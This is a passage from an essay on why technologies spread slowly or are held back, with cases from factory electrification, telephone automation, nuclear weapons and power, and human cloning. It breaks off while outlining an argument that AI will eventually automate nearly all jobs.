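Under *unit drive*, which spread in the 1920s, every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could occupy a lighter, single-story building, with machines in whatever order suited the work. David (1990) argued in *The Dynamo & the Computer* that the large savings came from these changes, and that owners could get them only by redesigning the factory. He blamed the delay mainly on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in the newsletter article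 *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*).

Suppose an old steam mill costs 100 a year to run. A new electric factory with the same output costs 80 a year to run and 300 to build, which adds 30 a year in interest and wear, for a total of 110. The mill's owner should keep it, because he can't recover what he spent building it. A newcomer should choose electricity, because a new steam mill would cost 250 to build and so 125 a year in all.

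In this example, competition does not force the old mill to close either. The newcomer needs to earn 110 a year and the mill only 100, so the newcomer cannot undercut the mill without losing money. The mill's owner should rebuild once repairs add more than 10 a year to his costs, or once electric factories improve enough to cost less than 100 a year in total. David found that the best electric factories appeared first in growing industries, such as tobacco and transport equipment, which had to put up new buildings anyway.

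Retrofitting could even make a factory look less productive. Owners who added motors often kept the old engines and belts, so they had more equipment for much the same output. Across American manufacturing, output per hour of work grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. The timing fits David's argument, though manufacturing also changed in other ways in the 1920s. A few older plants kept using electric motors to turn line shafts until the 1960s.

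### AT&T and the telephone operators

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889, and some independent companies soon adopted it. The American telephone company AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919, and it did not finish replacing the operators who connected calls by hand until 1978, according to *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021). Yet AT&T had few of the problems that economists usually blame for slow adoption, since it had plenty of capital, skilled engineers and its own equipment factory.

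Early automatic switches saved little money and gave no better service than a good operator. Operators were also hard to replace because they timed calls, wrote the tickets for customers' bills and helped people who did not know a number. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, exchanges and accounting, and teach millions of customers to dial. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T put letters beside the numbers on the dial to let them dial the start of the name.

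Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why it can be a mistake to automate one task alone. Suppose a job consists of switching and billing and costs 100 before any savings. Automating either task saves 15, and doing both the same way, by hand or by machine, saves 20. Doing both by hand therefore costs 80. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 85, because the company saves 15 but loses the 20. Automating both lowers it to 50, but the company still has to do enough of this work to pay for the machines.

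About 32% of AT&T's system had dial service by 1930, and about 60% by 1940. Most of the remaining delay came from small towns, and the last manual exchange served an island with about 2,000 people. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 100 subscribers have 4,950, but 10,000 have almost 50 million. This made large networks far harder for operators to manage, and automating them saved much more. Of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98% had at least some automatic service by 1940, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones.

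Some independent companies chose automatic switches for small rural exchanges because it was hard to staff a switchboard there all night. They wanted round-the-clock service, while AT&T mainly wanted to control the growing complexity of its city networks. The same kind of switch could therefore be worth having in a village for one company but only in a large city for another.

AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which may have made it less eager to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that automation took just as long abroad, from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state-owned organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison can't show what competition would have done. Competition might have pushed companies to automate sooner, or it might have divided customers among networks too small to justify the cost. Feigenbaum and Gross think the second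 is more likely, and cite a finding that cement plants with more competitors are less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns.

They contrast the telephone exchange with hybrid corn. Farmers could sow the new seed the next spring without changing much else about how they farmed, whereas AT&T had to redesign much of its business first. A rough guess at how fast a technology will spread should therefore account for how much else its users have to change.

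### Early arrival and limited use

Economists can measure when people in each country first used a technology and how much they went on to use it. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, did this for the last two centuries, and an earlier version of their paper lists 25 major technologies. They found that the delay before a technology reaches poor countries is now much closer to the delay in rich ones. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively people use a technology after it arrives has grown.

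Suppose a rich country adopts a technology and eventually has 80 units for every 100 people. A poor country might once have got it sixty years later and ended up with 40 units per 100 people. If the poor country now gets new technologies only ten years later but ends up with 8 units, the delay is shorter but the gap in use is much larger. A map of which countries have the technology at all would show only the shorter delay.

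Comin and Mestieri then estimated how much these patterns could have affected national incomes. In their model, late arrival explains a significant part of the growing income gap between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use explains the growing gap in the twentieth. In a working-paper version, they attributed 80% of the gap's growth since 1820 to these changes in how technology spread.

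That figure depends on their model, and in poor countries poverty is probably a cause of low machine use as well as a result of it. In the earlier example, low wages might reduce the saving from a tractor to 0.5 an acre, which would raise the threshold to 600 acres. A few large estates would then buy tractors, while the smaller farms around them would be right to keep their animals, even though the same tractor was on sale to all of them at the same price.

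## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Tractors and electric motors spread slowly even though no government blocked them. Governments have tried much harder to restrict nuclear technology, both as a weapon and as a source of electricity.

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power depend on the same chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a reactor, each split causes one more on average, which keeps the power steady, while in a bomb each causes about two. After 80 doublings, which take about a millionth of a second, the number of splits roughly equals the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. Most reactors need 3–5% and bombs usually about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level.

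Barnett and colleagues apply their argument about substitutes to nuclear power and nuclear weapons. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could replace it, but that nuclear weapons are far more powerful than any alternative, so many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. If this is right, most states able to build the bomb should have built it, and countries should have given up nuclear power mainly where something else was nearly as cheap.

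### How many states built the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested their own by 1964. These efforts weren't fully independent, since Soviet spies had copied American work and British scientists had taken part in it. Still, five governments were willing to pay for a bomb, so a different American president would probably have changed who built it first and when, but not whether it was built.

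Most other governments that considered the bomb never built one. In *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 16 or 17 that launched one (two versions of his summary differ), and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, instead count the states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, the two ways of making material for a bomb, and find 32. Lodgaard, reviewing a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, reports a stricter count of twenty states that could make enough material for at least one bomb between 1939 and 2012, including the ten that acquired weapons.

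| Group of states | Number | Acquired weapons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored a weapons programme (Bleek) | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Launched a programme (Bleek, higher count) | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Could enrich uranium or extract plutonium (Whitlark and Mehta) | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Could make enough material for one bomb (Lodgaard) | 20 | 10 | 50% |

These counts depend on definitions. Whitlark and Mehta say that 17 of their 22 unarmed states once had weapons programmes, many more than Bleek's figures allow, so they must be using "programme" more loosely. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) separates countries whose leaders only explored the idea from those with an active programme. It leaves out Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their soil after 1991 but never had operational control of them. Sagan (2010) warns that people often exaggerate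 how many states could build a bomb, as Greenpeace did in 2005 when it said 35 to 40 could do so within months.

On any of these counts, a large share of the states with the ability or the interest stopped short of building nuclear weapons, which surprised people at the time. According to a history reposted by Bunk, the CIA judged after India's 1974 nuclear test that ten more countries had the potential and the incentives to build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have done so since, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

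Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86% of them American or Russian. The world had more than 60,000 in 1986, according to Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons*. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are taking apart old warheads. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025.

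### Why capable states abstained

One reason is that some states could rely on an ally's weapons. West Germany and Japan faced nuclear-armed rivals and could have built bombs, but the United States promised to defend them. In Dafoe's terms, the promise relieved the competitive pressure on them. Allies could also use their ability to build a bomb as a bargaining tool. *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (Fuhrmann, 2025) describes how Spain showed the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, a study in 1973 indicating that it could build a bomb quickly, implying that the United States should do more to protect it. Whitlark and Mehta list Spain among the states that never had a weapons programme, so a state can benefit from the option of building a bomb without coming close to doing so.

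If security guarantees reduce interest in nuclear weapons, that interest should grow when people doubt the guarantees, and this may be happening in South Korea. In August 2026, President Trump abruptly ordered cuts to joint military exercises with South Korea. A Gallup Korea poll later that month found that 65% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). One poll can't show that the cuts changed anyone's mind. South Korea also has no large plant for making bomb material.

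Being able to build a bomb can also substitute for having one. Fuhrmann points out that a near-nuclear state can threaten to respond to an attack by building weapons and retaliating with them, or can leave its enemies unsure whether it already has them. Most states want nuclear weapons to deter attack, and an ally or a centrifuge plant can provide some of that deterrence, even though, as Barnett and colleagues rightly note, no other explosive comes close to a nuclear weapon.

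Iran shows how unreliable this substitute can be. Fuhrmann argued in April 2025 that the strategy works best for states that others believe are not trying to build a bomb, and that Iran did not meet this condition. Two months later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged most of its enrichment plants. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear facilities in the war that began in February 2026. In 2019 Whitlark and Mehta thought other states might imitate Iran because, unlike Iraq and Syria, it had not suffered attacks on its nuclear facilities. A government making the same comparison now might decide to stay well away from the threshold or to cross it as fast as possible.

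A third reason for restraint is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties (Kimball, 2025, *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*). States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and in return they can get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Although they were rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union both worked to keep their allies from acquiring nuclear weapons.

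Imperfect inspections can still deter a state from building a secret bomb. Suppose the bomb is worth 10 units to the state if the work goes undetected, while getting caught does 40 units of harm through sanctions and lost allies. If the chance of getting caught is p, the state's expected gain is 10(1 − p) − 40p, which is positive only when p is below 20%. If an ally's security guarantee reduces the bomb's value from 10 to 4, the expected gain is positive only when p is below about 9%. Guarantees and inspections therefore strengthen each other, although inspections would deter nobody if getting caught had no consequences.

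The treaty's own effect is hard to measure, because states that didn't want the bomb had little reason not to sign. It is also under strain. In May 2026, its five-yearly review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a document, which the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames mainly on a dispute over how to mention Iran. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025. The IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is. The bombing damaged Iran's programme more than inspectors could have, but it left the rest of the world knowing less about what remains.

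Neither an alliance nor the treaty easily explains why Sweden, Switzerland and South Africa have no nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland were neutral, had advanced industries and studied the bomb seriously after 1945. Sweden gave up its plans in the 1960s, after the governing Social Democrats disagreed over them and military planners began to worry that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. It may also have expected American help in a war despite its neutrality. Swiss voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, but their government signed the treaty in 1969 and never built a bomb, so public opposition can't fully explain Switzerland's decision.

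South Africa took apart its nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By then the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the white-minority government was moving towards negotiations that would end its rule. The government had less to fear from abroad, and it may not have wanted its successors to inherit the bomb.

Cost, risk, treaties, reputation and bureaucratic quarrels have all played a part in states' decisions to give up weapons, and records rarely show which was decisive. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas warns that people looking back tend to assume a state gave up a weapon only because it wouldn't have worked. Nuclear restraint probably had no single cause, which makes it more robust in one way, since a state that lost one reason to abstain often had others.

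The claim that some states will have nuclear weapons comes close to meeting the strong standard for unavoidability. It would probably have been true under many different leaders, and it is hard to reverse because a bomb becomes more valuable to its owner as others give theirs up. The stronger claim that every capable state will have nuclear weapons is false. Barnett and colleagues need only the weaker claim to show that nobody could prevent the bomb's invention. But they also say that "forgoing the technology entirely seems to be beyond our capabilities", and many individual countries, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, have forgone nuclear weapons for eighty years.

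### Where nuclear power grew and where it stopped

Nuclear power has done better than its reputation suggests, but it has grown much more slowly than electricity generation as a whole. Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9% of the world's electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Their share peaked at 17.5% in 1996, according to Brinkman's *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline* (2025). At that share, reactors would have produced about 5,250 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly twice their actual output.

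The number of reactors worldwide has fallen from 438 in 2002 to 404 at the start of 2026, according to figures quoted by RenewEconomy. China has added about 50 reactors over the past twenty years, while the rest of the world has lost about 50, according to TMIA's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, South Korea nearly a third and the United States a little under a fifth. Barnett and colleagues say that "we" nearly ended nuclear power in the United States. That is a fair description of new construction, but most of the old reactors are still running.

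Some countries have stopped using nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, little more than a year after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices sharply. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025. Belgium repealed its law requiring an end to nuclear power the same year, but still closed three reactors. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and has restarted only some. According to the German safety organisation GRS, 19 are still in long-term outage.

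Governments have recently become more supportive of nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *Fresh record set for nuclear generation in 2025* reports that if governments met all their targets, capacity would more than triple by 2050, from 423 gigawatts to 1,457. But about 550 gigawatts of this is not tied to a specific project, and the industry would eventually have to build about six times as fast as it does now. Only 11 countries had reactors under construction at the start of 2026, five fewer than two years earlier (Ihédate, 2026, *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*).

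### Regulation, building costs and cheap alternatives

Borretti blames regulation, calling nuclear power a valuable technology that is now "effectively illegal everywhere". This is an exaggeration, since builders started work on eleven reactors in 2025, nine of them in China, and the United States has no general ban on new ones. Regulation explains the closures in Germany and Taiwan well, because governments there shut down plants that could have kept running. It is a weaker explanation for why so few companies in other rich countries want to build new plants.

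The cost of construction is a large part of why nuclear power has not been adopted more widely. The two reactors completed at Vogtle, in the US state of Georgia, in 2023 and 2024 were seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. France's government has long supported nuclear power, but the country's newest reactor, at Flamanville, took 17 years to build and cost about four times as much as planned. Interest makes such delays more expensive. If a company borrows $10 billion at 7% and pays nothing back until the reactor opens, it owes about $14 billion after five years and $28 billion after fifteen.

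Regulation and construction costs are hard to separate, because safety rules can make a reactor slower and more expensive to build. Inexperienced contractors, bad welds and designs that change during construction can do the same. Comparing Flamanville with Vogtle can't show how much each factor matters, but Flamanville makes it doubtful that hostile politicians are the main problem.

Cheap alternatives made expensive reactors easier to refuse, but those alternatives have changed. When nuclear power's share began to fall in the late 1990s, its main rivals were coal and gas, and solar power was still far too expensive to compete. Solar panels and batteries matter much more now, and pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) quotes a 40% fall in the cost of battery storage in a single year.

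China shows the effect of alternatives most clearly, because its government strongly supports nuclear power. According to TMIA, China added 2.5 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in 2025 and about 275 gigawatts of solar in the first eleven months of the year. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so these capacity figures overstate how much electricity they generate relative to reactors. But if the panels average 12% of their maximum output and reactors 84%, the new panels will still produce about 16 times as much electricity as the new reactors. Nuclear power's share of Chinese electricity has fallen every year since it peaked at 5% in 2021, even though its output has grown, and this decline can be explained without a ban or public opposition.

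### Closing a reactor that still works

High construction costs may make refusing to build a new reactor the cheaper choice. But the owner of an existing reactor has already paid for it, so closing it early can raise the cost of electricity. A government that does so anyway seems to be acting against economic pressure.

The size of that pressure matters. Suppose a country closes six one-gigawatt reactors that run 84% of the time, producing about 44 million megawatt-hours a year. If replacement electricity costs 30 more per megawatt-hour, the country pays an extra 1.3 billion a year. Spread over national consumption of 500 million megawatt-hours, this adds 2.6 per megawatt-hour, or about 1% for households that pay 250 per megawatt-hour. If coal replaces the reactors, it also causes harm through air pollution and carbon emissions, which may be larger than the extra expense but doesn't appear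 on the bill.

Such a closure is a real choice, and it is evidence that societies don't always take the cheaper option. Voters can be willing to pay to avoid the risk of an accident, whether or not they judge that risk correctly. But the closure is weak evidence about technologies that are much harder to do without. A country that pays 1% more for electricity may lose a few factories to its neighbours, but it will stay independent. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that nuclear power was a fairly easy test of human control.

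### What the comparison says about substitutes

Nuclear weapons should have been the hard test of whether states can refuse a technology, and the results are better than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Substitutes make refusal easier, as coal and gas did for nuclear power, but states also made the bomb easier to refuse by coordinating to change each other's incentives. Allies promised protection, inspectors reduced the fear that a neighbour was arming in secret, and sanctions made building a bomb more expensive.

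A sceptic could argue that treaties and alliances limited the spread of nuclear weapons only because the weapons are so hard to make. Bomb material requires enrichment or reprocessing plants, which are expensive and which few organisations other than governments can build. Only 32 states have ever had such plants, so a few powerful countries could watch and threaten nearly everyone able to make the material. If a small company could make a bomb from ordinary parts, treaties and alliances would probably have failed long ago.

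This is a strong objection to treating the bomb as a model for other technologies, but it doesn't fully explain the restraint. Twenty-two of those 32 states had completed the hardest technical step and still did not acquire nuclear weapons. Poverty did not rule out that step, since North Korea managed it. Scarce materials made monitoring possible, but governments still had to decide to monitor and to offer other states a reason to abstain.

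Governments may also decide to make nuclear materials less scarce. In August 2026 the Trump administration sent Congress a nuclear agreement that could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich its own reactor fuel. A *New York Times* columnist, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, expects the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey to ask for similar terms if the agreement takes effect. Each new enrichment plant would give inspectors more to monitor and leave its owner with fewer steps to take if it decided to build a bomb.

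## Human cloning and technologies that were held back

Human cloning would be much harder for governments to monitor than the production of nuclear bomb material, which takes place in large plants that inspectors can find and count. Cloning a person would take human eggs, a microscope and very fine needles, which many fertility clinics already have. Yet Lin (2026) confirms in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that nobody has produced a cloned child. Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" to their view that people cannot forgo a technology.

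### From Dolly to the cloned monkeys

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996. They removed the nucleus from an egg, replaced it with the nucleus of a cell from an adult sheep, and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. Using this method with human cells to create a child would be *reproductive cloning*. In *research cloning*, scientists take stem cells from the embryo instead of starting a pregnancy.

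Governments reacted soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997. The American president called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and Britain's fertility regulator said it would not license any treatment that used the technique, according to *Using a moot to develop students’ understanding of human cloning*. More than 50 countries had banned human cloning by 2007.

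In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Every member state agreed with that aim, according to the Progress Educational Trust, but some wanted to ban research cloning too, while Britain and others wanted to protect it. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter (United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*). In March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity, which leaves each state to decide when that is.

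UNESCO, the UN's agency for science and culture, also failed to produce a binding ban. Its working group recommended one in 2008, withdrew the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010, before UNESCO dropped the subject in 2011 (Langlois, 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*). Brendan Tobin, a lawyer who had studied the problem for the United Nations University, thought human clones were "absolutely inevitable" (Leahy, 2007, *Reproductive Cloning Could Be "Inevitable"*).

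In January 2018 Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. According to CGTN's *Chinese scientists clone monkeys in world first*, they implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogates, and two healthy monkeys survived. One of the scientists, Mu-ming Poo, said "the barrier has been broken" (Lamy-Smith and Sheridan, 2018), but he expected society and governments would not allow the method's use on people.

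Cloning monkeys has remained difficult. *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2019) reported five clones from 325 embryos transferred to 65 surrogates. In *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues worked with another species, the rhesus monkey. They transferred 484 cloned embryos to 96 surrogates, and the only infant born alive died within a day. They found defects in the placentas, so they moved the inner cells of cloned embryos into the outer layer of ordinary embryos, the layer that forms most of the placenta. Eleven of these combined embryos produced one healthy male.

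At the 2018 rate, one live birth takes about 40 embryos and ten surrogates. Fertility doctors usually collect 10 to 20 eggs at a time, so a human clone would take two to four collections even if every egg gave a usable embryo. Pig breeders accept a lower success rate. *Ovulation Statuses of Surrogate Gilts Are Associated with the Efficiency* (Huan, Hu and colleagues, 2015) reports 119 live piglets from 13,620 cloned embryos, fewer than 1%. That can be worthwhile for a prize boar, which can sire litters within about a year, but few parents would accept so many failed pregnancies.

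The idea of cloning people persists. In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the startup R3 Bio had pitched "brainless" human clones as replacement bodies. The company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", according to Silicon Canals.

### Editing embryos

People have already gone further with heritable editing, which means changing an embryo's genes in a way the child can pass on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he said he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A Chinese court later revealed a third child. He spent three years in prison and was fined three million yuan, about $430,000, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

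Somebody used CRISPR on embryos that became children only about six years after it became an editing tool. But no clinic went on to offer the procedure. In 2020 an international commission set out conditions for allowing heritable editing, but found it "difficult to envision" how doctors could check an edited embryo, because they can safely remove only a few cells and the embryo may be a *mosaic*, in which the edit has worked in some cells and not in others. American university laboratories mostly kept to an informal agreement not to edit embryos at all.

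That agreement is weakening. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes three startups that considered editing embryos for pregnancies: Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. Between March and September, a team at Columbia University reported that it had edited single-cell embryos with a more precise tool, but most of the embryos were still mosaics, and the team called clinical use premature. By September, Origin was arguing that it might be time to reconsider the ban on gene-edited babies (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

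Governments have been more cautious. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is still illegal in the United States, although the ban depends on a budget provision that Congress has to renew each year. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after criticism, and began a wider consultation in October 2026. The same month, two bioethicists writing in the medical journal JAMA called for enforceable international rules (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

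The medical demand for heritable editing is small, because parents can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. If each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene that causes disease only in people with two, each embryo has a one in four chance of the disease, and the chance that all five embryos in a group of five have it is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. Testing can't help if both parents have two faulty copies, but a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put the number of births to such couples in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. At a meeting in Berkeley in 2025, the biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry concluded that heritable editing "is Only for Enhancement". More parents might pay for a smarter or taller child, but many experts doubt that editing can produce one.

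### The argument that cloning pays off too slowly

Barnett and colleagues defend their view by arguing that cloning would take "many decades, if not centuries" to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Their rule that restraint fails applies to technologies whose advantages are quick and overwhelming.

A long delay before a technology's benefits arrive reduces the pressure to adopt it. Suppose a government expects a group of cloned scientists to be worth 1,000 to the country in 30 years. If it discounts the future at 5% a year, that gain is worth 231 today, whereas the same gain two years away would be worth 907. Politicians who expect to leave office in five years may ignore the later gain altogether.

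Rivals also have time to respond. A child cloned in the year Dolly was announced would still have been in primary school when the UN passed its declaration. If a state had started cloning its best engineers, other states could have imposed sanctions, negotiated or started their own programmes long before the first clones were old enough to work as engineers. The American government did not have that much time with encryption, which spread around the world within a few years.

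Barnett and colleagues could make this argument more strongly. Human cloning may not have been feasible in 1997, since nobody cloned a monkey by the same method until two decades later. If we count from 2018, restraint has lasted only eight years.

But their argument is about competition between nations or companies, and a couple who want a baby would be willing to wait nine months. Tobin expected the demand for cloning to come from tens of millions of infertile couples. A few of them and one willing clinic would have been enough for someone to adopt the technology, whatever its effect on national income. The slow payoff can't explain why this hasn't happened, and better explanations are the risk to mother and child, the threat of prison, and the other ways of having a child.

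The argument is also hard to test, because Barnett and colleagues give no date. If "many decades" means sixty years from Dolly, for example, then people still refusing to use safe and useful cloning in 2057 would be evidence against it.

Embryo editing may provide an earlier test. Like clones, edited children would take decades to give a country any advantage, so if a slow national payoff is enough to keep a technology out of use, clinics won't sell edits for a long time. If clinics start selling them in the 2030s because parents will pay, the slow national payoff matters less than Barnett and colleagues suppose. This would undermine their explanation for the absence of cloning, but it would support their larger claim that people eventually adopt what they can.

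### Did anyone want clones?

The UN negotiations on human cloning are good evidence that governments readily gave up the kind of cloning they didn't want, but that those with something to lose refused to give up research cloning. Governments agreed almost immediately that nobody should clone children, then argued for four years about research cloning, which some of them hoped would lead to new treatments. Britain voted against the resulting declaration and said the declaration would not affect its research.

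No government has shown signs of wanting cloned citizens, and most infertile couples had close substitutes, including IVF and donated eggs or sperm. But the bans may have kept demand low. If cloning had been legal, clinics would have had a reason to improve it, and more people might have asked for it once it was safer. Still, the bans on reproductive cloning have mostly held back people who weren't very tempted, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban could hold against strong demand.

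Countries that also banned research cloning gave up more. They were fortunate that in 2006 and 2007 scientists learned to turn ordinary body cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells. Researchers could then pursue many of the same treatments without cloning an embryo, so countries gave up less by keeping the bans.

### Maas's catalogue

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, decided against it or abandoned it after development. He distinguishes cases where one party chose restraint alone, where several parties coordinated it, and where outsiders imposed it. He also rates how strong each case is, though he calls the ratings subjective and says that many of the cases need much more investigation.

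His essay for Verfassungsblog gives examples. People had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up the loom, in 1733. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. The physicist Edward Teller designed a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The essay also lists French hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft.

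Maas suspects that the real number is higher, because technologies that nobody builds leave few records. He may be right, but a list like this can't show how often restraint succeeds, because it leaves out the tempting technologies that people adopted. Some entries also look doubtful. One is a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, where villagers kept large numbers of guns.

### Restraint or a bad investment?

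Many abandoned technologies, such as supersonic airliners, may not have been worth having. Air France and British Airways flew Concorde from 1976 to 2003, and it crossed the Atlantic in about half the usual time. But it carried only about 100 passengers and burned a great deal of fuel. Suppose a supersonic flight costs 100,000 and carries 100 people, while an ordinary jet costs 120,000 and carries 400. The cost per seat is 1,000 on the supersonic flight and 300 on the ordinary jet. If the supersonic flight saves four hours, the extra 700 is worth paying only for passengers who value their time at more than 175 an hour.

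Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in 1973, largely because of cost, so their decision is a poor example of restraint. Politics played some part, because the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land that year on account of the noise. The ban removed many routes on which Concorde might have made money, but airlines also showed little interest in adding it to the ocean routes that remained open.

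A case should count as restraint only if people who were able to develop or use a technology expected a net gain from it and still held back. The test depends on their expectations at the time, since a project that looks hopeless now may have looked promising then. The gain has to be measured in things like money, power or safety, without counting their moral objections. Otherwise everyone who refuses a technology on principle would count as having expected a loss, and no case could pass. If a law stopped them, the test applies to the people who made the law.

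AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* uses a similar standard. It looks for cases where concern about ethics or harm to others overcame a strong incentive.

The English sawmills fail this test. Investors stayed away because they feared breaking a law that Parliament had never made, so nobody had decided to forgo the benefits. The case is still evidence that a mistaken belief can delay a useful machine for a very long time.

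Teller's bomb probably fails too. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with its yield to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb 10,000 times as powerful as a one-megaton bomb destroys only about 460 times the area. Ten thousand one-megaton bombs would destroy more than twenty times the area Teller's would, and a commander could aim them at different targets. A state that already had such bombs gave up very little by not building Teller's.

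Weather control is harder to judge. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over South-East Asia so that rain would turn enemy supply routes to mud. The essay in Verfassungsblog credits treaties with ending such programmes, but the treaty against hostile weather modification opened for signature in 1977, five years after the seeding ended. The treaty may have stopped the Americans from starting again. Whether they gave up a net gain depends on how well they thought the seeding had worked, and its effect was difficult to measure even at the time.

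Whether blocking OGAS counts as restraint depends on whose gain one considers. The network might have helped the Soviet economy, but it threatened ministries that wanted to keep control of their information and budgets. Officials who blocked it to protect their ministries were not showing restraint, even if the country lost by it.

The same problem affects vaccine challenge trials, one of the cases AI Impacts has investigated in more depth, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. AI Impacts estimates the value forgone during the COVID-19 pandemic at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. Most of that would have gone to the public. An ethics board that approved a trial could expect blame if a volunteer died and little credit for the lives an earlier vaccine saved, so it gave up little by refusing.

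## AI at work and the argument that full automation must come

Barnett and colleagues set human cloning aside because its benefits would take a long time to arrive. They expect the benefits of AI to be quick and very large, so if their view holds for any technology, it should hold for AI. In their essay, they argue against the hope that companies will build AI tools that help workers but not AI agents that replace them.

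### The argument step by step

The essay doesn't number its premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine could in principle do any task that a person does.
2. An AI that helps a worker still needs the worker's time. An AI that replaces the worker does not, so its owner can multiply its output without hiring anyone.
3. In the long run, full replacements will therefore be far more competitive than tools.
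4. So someone will create them.
5. Companies that use them will do better than companies that don't, which will have to adapt or struggle.
6. A country that refuses AI will soon lag well behind the countries that use it.
7. So AI will eventually do virtually every human job.

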